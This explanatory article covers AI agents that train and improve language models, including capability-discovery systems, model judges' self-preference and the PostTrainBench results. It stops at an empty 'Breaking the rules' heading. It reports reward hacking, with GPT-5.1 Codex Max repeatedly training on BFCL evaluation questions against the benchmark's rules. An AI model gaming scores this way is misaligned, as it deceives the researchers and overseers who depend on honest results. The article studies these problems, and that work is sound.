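# AI agents that try to improve their own underlying models

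## What it means for an agent to improve its own model

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run programs, read the results and keep working on a task for hours. Companies that build language models now use agents to help build the next ones by writing training code, fixing research software and running experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 calls this delegation of research and development AI R&D automation, and notes that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. An agent that improves its own model would be doing one kind of AI research. It would find something its language model does badly, change the training, and show that the new version does better.

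### From text prediction to agents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next words more probable. The resulting pretrained model is awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

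Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) surveys the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on examples of instructions with good responses. For InstructGPT, an early assistant, OpenAI also trained a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights towards answers with high predicted ratings. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can do without the ratings. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The training recipe consists of the data, the learning algorithm, its settings and the code that runs everything.

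The model itself only produces text. It can act because of the agent scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model and consists of prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. The control loop sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run a Python script. The scaffold runs the script, pastes the output below the command, and sends the whole text back to the model for the next command. A few hundred turns of this can produce a working training run, while the weights of the model giving the commands stay fixed.

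The underlying model is the model whose weights the agent runs on. The target model is the model the agent is trying to improve, which may be the underlying model itself, a copy of it, or a much smaller model.

### The improvement loop

Suppose a small model adds two-digit numbers reliably but gets only 12 of 100 four-digit multiplications right. An agent trying to fix this would go through six steps.

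1. It finds the weakness. The agent runs the model on thousands of problems of different lengths and sees where accuracy collapses. It also needs a cause. If accuracy jumps when the prompt tells the model to write out its working, the model has the skill and fails to use it; if accuracy stays at 12%, the skill is probably missing.
2. It proposes a change, for instance fine-tuning on 50,000 multiplications with every carried digit written out.
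3. It implements the change. Ordinary code can generate the problems and compute the answers, but there is room for dull mistakes here, such as a script that drops leading zeros and so teaches the model wrong arithmetic.
4. It trains the model. This is usually the expensive step, because it occupies specialised chips for hours or days, and a bad idea costs as much to train as a good one.
5. It scores the result on fresh problems, and on unrelated tasks as well, since training on arithmetic can damage other abilities. The size of the test matters. On 100 problems, luck alone typically moves the score of a half-right model by about five points in either direction. On 10,000 problems it moves the score by half a point.
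6. It keeps or discards the change. If the gain is real and nothing else has dropped, the new weights become the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the agent goes back to the old version and records what failed.

The scorer is the program that determines whether a change counts as an improvement, and it is the source of much of the trouble in this field. For example, if the test consists of multiplication problems and the agent has access to them, it could train the model on those problems. The score would rise to nearly 100%, but the model would still be unable to multiply. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The usual defence is a held-out test that the agent cannot see or optimise against while it works.

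These steps call for different skills. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of people from AI companies, government and universities, distinguishes the work of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results, deciding which ideas deserve computing time) from that of research engineers (writing the code, watching for crashes, fixing bugs). Diagnosing the arithmetic failure and choosing a remedy are scientists' work, while building the dataset and running the training are engineers' work. An agent that carries out all the steps has to do both jobs. When the workshop met in July 2025, engineering, especially coding, was one of the areas where AI appeared to help most.

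### What an agent can change

Training data is the most accessible target. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of the FineWeb-Edu dataset had a language model rate web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to select the more educational pages from a much larger collection. Models trained on the smaller set scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, and 24% higher on ARC, a set of science questions. People designed that pipeline and the model only rated the pages, but an agent could in principle design one too. A model can also generate its own training data. In a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for many problems, then trains on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. For reinforcement learning, the data consists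 of practice tasks with automatic scoring. One company employee at the Toner workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of these, far more than he could have built himself.

An agent can also change the learning algorithm. It can adjust settings, such as how far each update moves the weights or how many times the model sees each example, or it can change the method itself. For example, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, normally trains an extra network to estimate how good a result to expect, and compares each attempt with that estimate. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues trace to a 2024 model called DeepSeekMath, removes the extra network. Instead, the model answers the same problem several times, and each attempt is compared with the group's average. If two of eight attempts at a multiplication are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and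 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. People invented GRPO, and whether agents can invent methods of that kind, rather than find better settings for existing ones, is a harder question than whether they can run the loop.

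An agent can also speed up the low-level code that runs the arithmetic of training on the chips. Faster code produces essentially the same model, but if a ten-hour run now takes eight hours, the same chips can run a quarter more experiments in the same time. Speedups are also comparatively easy to score, by checking that the new code gives the same output as the old and timing both.

An agent can also change the weights directly, without a training run. It can average the weights of two models that share an ancestor, or have one network compute the weights of another. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the second approach to networks from the early 1990s, including one that learned to modify its own weights. But a model has billions of weights with no individual meaning, which makes them hard for an agent or a person to edit by hand. A training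 script is text, which language models handle well, so most agents work on the training recipe and leave the weights to the training algorithm.

### Why a better scaffold leaves the model as it was

The agent can also give a calculator to the model that cannot multiply, by adding a tool to the scaffold and a line in the prompt about when to use it. Four-digit multiplication then comes out right nearly every time. The change takes minutes and requires no training run.

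But the weights haven't changed. In a different scaffold without the calculator, the model again gets 12 out of 100. The gain is real, since the user wanted correct products and gets them, but it is a gain in the agent and not in the underlying model. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are typically quicker and easier to undo, while changes to the weights take longer but are more durable, and their benefits can spread across many tasks.

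*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) presents a model of the process in which the frozen weights limit how much an agent can gain by rewriting its scaffold. A calculator, for example, does not help a model that cannot work out which two numbers to multiply. The paper also concludes that an inspector who checks only whether the weights have changed will miss a system that has become more capable through its scaffold.

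The boundary is less clear than the calculator example suggests. A developer can record how the model uses the calculator and then train the model on those recordings, changing its weights so that it learns when to call the tool. Liu and colleagues count several such systems, including Toolformer, as changes to the model, which seems right because the change ends up in the weights. Systems that rewrite only their scaffolds are still relevant to agents that train models, because an agent with better tools may do better research.

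### From proof to testing

The ambition to build self-improving machines is much older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He gave no procedure for this, but Schmidhuber (2003) did in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program whose initial code includes a formal description of its hardware, its rewards and the code itself, together with a routine that searches for proofs. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that switching now yields higher expected reward than leaving the code alone. This standard is demanding because leaving the code alone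 includes the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite. The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which for real AI systems means nearly all of them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that even an extra testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Their system instead runs each modified version of the agent on a coding benchmark. It edits only the scaffold, and they left the training of new models to future work. Anyone with enough computing time can run a benchmark, but a change that passes can still worsen performance on tasks the benchmark leaves out.

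### Three questions to ask of any case

Researchers and companies apply the phrase "self-improvement" to very different things, and three questions sort out most of the confusion.

In many self-improvement experiments, the agent trains a different model from the one it runs on, which is why Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. The strongest agents mostly run on commercial models whose weights only the owner can change, and retraining a model of that size costs far more than most researchers can spend, so the agent trains a small, freely available model instead. Success shows that the agent can do the work of training. It is weaker evidence that the agent could improve itself, partly because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and partly because a large model can teach a small one skills the large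 model already has. An agent working on its own underlying model can't gain a missing skill this way, so it must get the skill from practice against a reliable checker, new data, or a better learning method.

*Who chose the goal and the scorer?* In the arithmetic example, a person could specify both in one sentence, and the scorer would be nearly perfect. The goal "make the model better at research" has no such scorer, and an agent free to invent one might choose one that is easy to satisfy. Yang and colleagues allow self-improvement to include outside teachers and automatic evaluators, provided that the loop runs without continuous human supervision. That is a reasonable convention, but "self" may then include a good deal of human judgment built into the test beforehand. Schmidhuber raised a similar problem in 1987 with EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s that rewrote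 its own rules of thumb for solving problems. He objected that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Methods for improving language models still depend on a good judge. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), every category of method in its survey "lives or dies by the reliability of its improvement signal".

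*Does the improved model carry out the next round?* Suppose the agent runs on model A and spends ten rounds on the arithmetic of model B. B gets better each time, and A does all the work each time, exactly as well as it did at the start. In a closed loop, B would take over as the researcher. Liu and colleagues write a round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

where *X* is the thing under modification, Φ is the feedback, *I* is the "improver" (whatever proposes, evaluates and applies the changes) and *k* counts the versions. The subscript on *I* is the important part. While A does all the work, *X* changes from round to round and *I* does not.

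Recursive self-improvement requires each round to make the system better at improving itself, which a closed loop does not guarantee. B might be excellent at multiplication when it takes over but no better at choosing which experiment to run next. Usage varies on this point. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies the term whenever an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for further improvement. According to the AI Security Institute's primer, the term often means full automation. A company whose staff and models build each new model together could meet the looser definition while being far from fully automated. Even a fully automated loop could run for many rounds with each gain smaller than the last.

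## Agents that search a model for weaknesses

An agent can diagnose a model's weakness in more or less detail. In the multiplication example, a low score shows only that the model fails, and sorting the errors by the length of the numbers shows where, but neither shows why. The training data may have contained few long multiplications, post-training may have taught the model to answer without writing out its working, or the architecture (the layout of the network) may handle long chains of carried digits poorly. The cause matters because adding 50,000 multiplications to the training data would fill a gap there but might do little to fix a flaw in the architecture.

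Developers usually begin to look for a model's weaknesses with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark reveals only the failures its makers thought to test for, and Yang and colleagues add that fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date. An agent could instead keep writing new questions.

### A model that writes the tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks to search for weaknesses in another, the "subject". In the main experiment, both were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

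The scientist writes each task as a short Python program in a format borrowed from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The program contains two versions of the task, the instructions for the subject, and a scoring function. In the simplest example, the versions are "Hello, world!" and "Greetings, universe!", the instruction is to repeat the message exactly, and the scoring function compares the subject's reply with the message. A short story has no single right answer, so the scoring function sends the subject's text and a list of criteria to GPT-4o, which answers yes or no.

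An archive of tasks starts with a few trivial ones. In each round, the scientist sees the code of an earlier task and summaries of several others, then drafts a new one. It can revise the draft up to five times. Each time, it sees how the subject did, looks for bugs and ambiguities, and can make the task harder if the subject found it easy. The draft then goes through a novelty filter. An embedding model converts the task's description into a list of numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers. The program uses these to find the five closest tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with them. The subject attempts each task five times and passes if it succeeds in at least 60% of its attempts. After the last round, a clustering algorithm groups the tasks, and the scientist names the groups and writes a report on the subject's strengths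 and failures.

Over 5,000 rounds this produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, without anyone having to choose where to look. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task kept, and roughly one proposal in five was still passing the novelty filter at the end. GPT-4o failed some tasks that look trivial. Told to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. Told to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "dog" unchanged. A person trying out the model might also have found either failure.

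The pass rates for each group show roughly where the model is weak. GPT-4o passed 55% of the tasks in advanced mathematics and 70% of the puzzles. It passed every task in dialogue writing, legal drafting and recipes. Those perfect scores are somewhat doubtful, because a program can rarely check such work and GPT-4o was largely grading its own work.

Lu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the scientist with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, as the subject. Llama's pass rate on puzzles was only 28%, and on one logic puzzle it repeated the same deductions until it ran out of space. GPT-4o can't have been repeating reports of Llama 3's weaknesses, because its training data ended in October 2023, before Llama 3 came out. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o as the subject, the archive grew to 2,873 tasks, many of them about quantum-inspired biology or invented alien languages.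 The choice of scientist evidently has a large effect on what the search covers. The tasks a model selects as interesting may also have little to do with the failures that trouble its users.

### How far the scores agreed with people

To check the results, Lu and colleagues recruited people online who had used language models, and showed them tasks together with GPT-4o's answers. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic scorer's, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 is 1 when the two agree perfectly, and it drops when the scorer passes answers that people failed or fails answers that people passed.) When they disagreed, the scorer was more often too lenient than too strict. But it sometimes rejected correct answers, such as 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2*x*² + 3*x* − 5 = 0.

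Participants and the automatic scorer agreed least on the tasks that participants rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, the share of answers that participants accepted fell steeply, while the share that the scorer accepted hardly changed. This is a serious defect in a tool for finding weaknesses, since models are most likely to be weak on hard tasks. However, the human verdicts on these tasks are also shaky, because participants had at most two minutes per task.

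One result that the paper presents as a surprising success contains an error that got through every stage. GPT-4o wrote a task that gives three views of a solid object and asks for a description of the object. Read literally, the front view is seven units high (a square of four units with a triangle of three on top) and the side view is five, so the views contradict each other. GPT-4o still confidently described a pyramid, and the scorer passed the answer.

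The system also failed to pick out which of its findings mattered. When Lu and colleagues asked survey participants which results surprised them, the participants marked about 37%, too many to be useful. The model's predictions of what would surprise people were unreliable. The researchers ended up choosing the highlights by hand, and they recommend using the system alongside existing tests rather than in place of them.

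### From a weak skill to training data

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to a training plan than a list of 1,330 tasks does. It starts from a benchmark the model has already been tested on and uses a language model to label every question with the skill it requires, such as using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. An embedding model turns the labels into numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these to split the questions into smaller and smaller groups, down to single questions. The language model then names each group by summarising the groups below it. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the root and narrower skills further down.

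At each branch, the program tests whether the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold by more than chance would explain. It reports the branch as a weakness only if the larger branches directly beneath it fail as well. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic operations, the program searches the branches beneath algebra and reports abstract algebra instead. An overall score hides much of the variation between topics. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting arrangements but only 49.1% of those on trigonometry in geometry.

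Nobody has a complete list of a model's true weaknesses, so it's hard to check whether a method has found them. Zeng and colleagues therefore simulated a model whose weaknesses they had chosen. In the harshest version, the model had a 70% chance of solving a MATH problem that required none of ten chosen skills and a 14% chance of solving one that required just one of them. When each method reported ten weaknesses, *EvalTree* scored an F1 of 0.75 at recovering the chosen ones, and two earlier methods scored 0.64 and 0.52.

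The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 128 new problems with solutions, which GPT-4o mini wrote to target nine weaknesses that the tree had found in the model. For comparison, GPT-4o mini wrote the same number of problems from a general description of mathematical reasoning. On test problems not used in the diagnosis, the targeted data raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five runs, which was two and a half times the gain from the generic data. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, targeted data raised a different small model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%. In both cases, the targeted data also led to higher scores than data based on the two earlier diagnostic methods.

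The comparison is fair because the amount of data and the model writing it were the same, and only the data's target differed. So knowing where a model is weak does help to improve it. The gain on MATH is modest in absolute terms, about 37 more problems solved out of 1,000. A simpler way of building the tree did just as well on MATH (52.9%) but worse on DS-1000 (33.4%), so it is unclear how precise the diagnosis has to be. Some of the gain over the starting point may come from the solutions, which a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, supplied. A model working on its own weaknesses would not have that help.

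### Why a model is a doubtful judge of itself

A model that examines itself may overlook its errors because it judges its answers using the same false beliefs that produced them. A different model may also overlook them, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked among those options at random. They agreed about 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

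Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and its checker gets 20 of those 30 wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 20, the checker approves 12 wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors inflated scores when they used one model, the judge, as the answer key for others, and the inflation was often worse for models from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. In a closed loop, a model that graded its successor this way would miss some of the successor's improvement.

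A model may also fail to correct an error in its own answer that it can correct elsewhere. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by inserting the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. The "blind spot" is the proportion of its accuracy that the model loses when the mistake appears to be its own. For example, a model that corrects the mistake 80% of the time in the user's message but 28% of the time in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%.

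That figure should be read with caution, because the experimenter planted the mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share of the errors but hadn't used it, while the rest may have been beyond them. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot even on planted mistakes. Most current agents run on reasoning models, so lack of knowledge is probably a larger problem for them than failure to use it.

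*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models also prefer their own writing. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, and the bias persisted with and without a list of marking criteria. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias by about a tenth of a place.

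*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) attributes much of judges' measured preference for their own answers to uncertainty. Judges make more mistakes on questions they can't answer, and those are the same questions on which their own answers are wrong. A judge that is guessing will sometimes vote for its own bad answer, so the proper comparison is how often it votes for an equally bad answer from another model. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference also appeared in stronger models. Among the Qwen 2.5 models on a test of general helpfulness, it was around zero up to 3 billion weights and rose to 12 percentage points at 32 billion.

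Ansari and colleagues' method holds the answer fixed, which rules out better quality as the reason a model ranks its own answers highly. It doesn't rule out uncertainty or error. A model with a false belief about a drug will write it down and later approve it, even without a bias toward its own writing. The mistake gets through whether the cause is that bias or the false belief.

### What a different checker changes

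The easiest measure is to show a model its own work as if it were someone else's. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may already do this, because one agent's output becomes another's input. This could help with errors the model can already fix, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

Using a different model as judge removes the direct conflict of interest, but the judge also needs to come from a different model family. Most of the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, favoured models from their own family more than human raters and unrelated judges did. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several families. Judges on such panels may still favour models that behave like them, according to research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), and the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured remain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric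 Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and finds that the two make many of the same mistakes, so agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

It is much better to use a checker that doesn't rely on a model's beliefs, such as running a program to see whether it works. Lu and colleagues used such checks where they could, but in their system the scientist writes both the task and the checking code, so a wrong belief about the answer can end up in the code. When only a judge can grade the work, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring its errors against known correct answers, separately for every model it is to grade. Skipping this step becomes more dangerous once a system starts to act on its own verdicts. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the scores a system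 uses to accept its changes can rise while its correctness on outside tests falls.

### Finding the cause

Lu's and Zeng's systems both show where a model fails, using groups and branches that describe kinds of task, but neither tests an explanation for the failures. People designed both procedures in advance, with language models filling in the steps, so neither system is an agent planning its own investigation.

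Tsui's study shows the work involved in finding the cause of a weakness. Models used words such as "wait" and "but" far more often when a mistake was in the user's message than when the same mistake was in their own answer. Tsui then counted these words in the datasets that developers use for post-training. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. This suggested that the models rarely corrected themselves because their training data contained few examples of self-correction.

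A count like that shows only a correlation, so Tsui tested the effect of changing the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with many corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those examples came from outside mathematics, but the blind spot shrank on mathematical problems too, so the training can't have worked mainly by teaching the model more mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, with no training, cut the blind spot by 89% on average across the models, so they already had the ability to correct their mistakes.

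A person did this research. An agent could carry out each step, but it would need to see the training data and be able to retrain the model, and for a commercial model only the owner can provide both kinds of access. The agent would also have to come up with the explanation and design an experiment that could disprove it.

An agent can sometimes reduce a weakness without knowing its cause. Zeng and colleagues never established why Llama was weak at the nine skills, and more practice helped anyway. But in another case their tree found, the same approach would have been a bad mistake. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. The researchers read the requests and found that many were abusive. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of them as toxic,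 against 4.7% on the site as a whole. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters in this branch chose it 87% of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes because it refused, so an agent that took the low ranking for a weakness would have trained the model to comply.

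## PostTrainBench: agents given ten hours to train a small model

An agent that can find a weakness may still be unable to write a working training script. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole improvement loop. It gave each agent a small pretrained model, a benchmark and ten hours, and told it to train the model to score as high as possible.

### The task

The four pretrained models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. The seven benchmarks were GSM8K (school arithmetic), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), HumanEval (short Python functions), BFCL (calling software functions), ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) and HealthBench-Easy (conversations about health). Programs scored the first five,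 and GPT-5-mini judged the writing and the health advice. Each agent worked on the 28 pairs of model and benchmark separately, so a full set of runs produced 28 different models. The leading agents completed the full set three times.

The machine had unrestricted internet access and one H100, an Nvidia chip that rents for about $3 an hour. It had the standard software libraries but no training code, training data or suggested settings. Nobody answered the agent's questions during a run. The rules forbade agents from training on the benchmark's questions or answers, altering the scoring script, or starting from any model except the one supplied. The last rule prevented agents from downloading the version that the model's maker had already post-trained.

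However, agents could run the benchmark as often as they liked through the scoring script, so it was not strictly a held-out test. Under the rules, an agent could train ten versions and submit the one with the highest score, which would partly reflect luck.

### How to read the average

The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The pretrained models averaged 7.5% before post-training, and the versions post-trained by their makers averaged 51.1%.

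These are weighted averages. A benchmark's weight depends on the gap between the makers' versions and the untrained models:

*w* = 1 / (official score − untrained score)

Rank and colleagues then scale the weights to add up to 1. The gap is 83.5 points on function calling and 27.5 on competition mathematics, so a point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much as one gained in function calling. Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points.

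| Benchmark | Weight | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
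| BFCL | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The threefold rise from 7.5% to 23.2% overstates the gain in ability because the starting figure is artificially low. Before the agents trained them, the models scored 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. They scored below chance because they often failed to give an answer in the form the scoring program expected. The benchmark presents its questions in a chat format, which a model that has only been pretrained has not learned to use.

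For the second column of scores, Rank and colleagues removed much of this handicap by putting a few solved examples in the prompt and dropping the chat format, without changing the weights. The average rose to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat that by 5.1 points, and function calling accounts for the whole difference. On the other six benchmarks combined, the models scored slightly lower after ten hours of training by the agent than they did with a few examples in the prompt.

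The training was still useful, since people want a model that answers properly without being shown how each time. But it mostly taught the models to follow a format, and Rank and colleagues interpreted the results similarly. They expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format answers correctly. They thought getting near 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, teaching by a stronger model, or new methods.

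### One narrow target against a general model

The comparison with the 51.1% is also unfair, partly to the agent and partly to the companies. Companies spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training, with expert teams and many rounds of revision, while the agent had one chip for ten hours. (Other experiments have given agents weeks, and OpenAI has used an agent to post-train a product model.) But a company has to produce a single model that can chat, write code, speak several languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent produced a separate model for each test, and the benchmark scored each model only on that test, so the agent lost no points if training on function calling ruined a model's arithmetic.

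This helps explain why agents sometimes beat the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's version gets 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, against 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had trained the model to use tools.

Function calling is an unusually good skill for an agent to train into a small model. The model reads a request, such as one for the weather in Oslo, along with a description of an available function, and has to write a call to that function with exactly the right values. Only a correct call scores, so the agent can tell whether each attempt succeeded and see what went wrong. Public datasets contain many similar examples, and the skill is mostly copying the right details into a strict format, which a model with 4 billion weights can learn quickly. Competition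 mathematics has an equally clear score but requires an ability the model mostly lacks. Opus 4.6 raised the average AIME score from 1.7% to only 5.0%.

Another reason for caution about the 89% is that GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions. The public BFCL dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and across 12 runs on this benchmark the agent used them with three of the four models. Runs caught breaking the rules receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed inspection. Rank and colleagues also count a third win, 33% against 31% for Gemma-3-4B on GPQA, and call it substantial. With 448 questions, chance shifts each score by about two points, so this result looks more like a tie.

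### Ten hours of work

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. The model initially got 0 of 20 right. The agent found a public set of coding problems, wrote a training script, and filtered out any problems that resembled the test. It then started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. The run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, but the resulting model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. Once the agent fixed that, the model scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, after 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. The agent recovered from every failure, but an experienced engineer would have estimated how long the first run would take before starting it.

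Many agents didn't use all ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex at its medium reasoning setting stopped after 53 minutes on average. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often finished in under ten. More time helped the agents that used it, though Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours. The PostTrainBench leaderboard now has separate entries for agents that a person prompted to continue each time they stopped early.

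The scaffold mattered a lot for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, barely above the score with no training. Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code.

Agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. They repeatedly rewrote their scripts to change the data and settings (Opus 4.6 typically produced three to eight versions per task). Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, and the method was always GRPO, applied after a round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two-thirds of the time.

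LoRA was often a poor choice here. A chat model has to produce a special marker when its answer is finished, and a pretrained model has not learned to do this. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often ran LoRA on a few hundred examples and left the settings for this marker unchanged, so the trained model kept writing past its answer. In a sample of 100 recorded runs on similar tasks, 23 had trouble with the marker and 22 used too little data. Some agents also tried one recipe after another without reading the answers the model got wrong. Of GPT-5.4's 586 rounds of training on PostTrainBench, 112 improved the score.

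### When the task calls for reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, so reinforcement learning matters more when the model being trained is already as good as the available examples. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can set up reinforcement learning. Its six tasks range from training against fixed rules to "online" reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in an environment, the agent's code collects the attempts, and each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. The online version is harder to engineer because the environment, the running model and the training program must work together.

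The most impressive result came on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One run raised the target model's success rate from about 6% to 93.28% by fine-tuning it on examples and then training it with GRPO. The first stage matters because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If a model has a 6% chance of succeeding on each attempt and makes eight attempts at a game, all eight fail about 61% of the time. The attempts then all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that game. The initial fine-tuning makes successes common enough to learn from.

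ALFWorld was also the only task on which online reinforcement learning worked best. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research through web search, the gain was 2.75 points, within measurement noise. With the scaffold held fixed, the improvement on interactive tasks ranged from almost nothing to 78 percentage points depending on the agent's underlying model. The May 2026 revision of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* also reports that single runs differed widely across agents, and concludes that stable reinforcement learning run by agents "remains rare". The 93% result therefore shows that an agent can succeed, but is little evidence of how often agents do.

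### Breaking the rules

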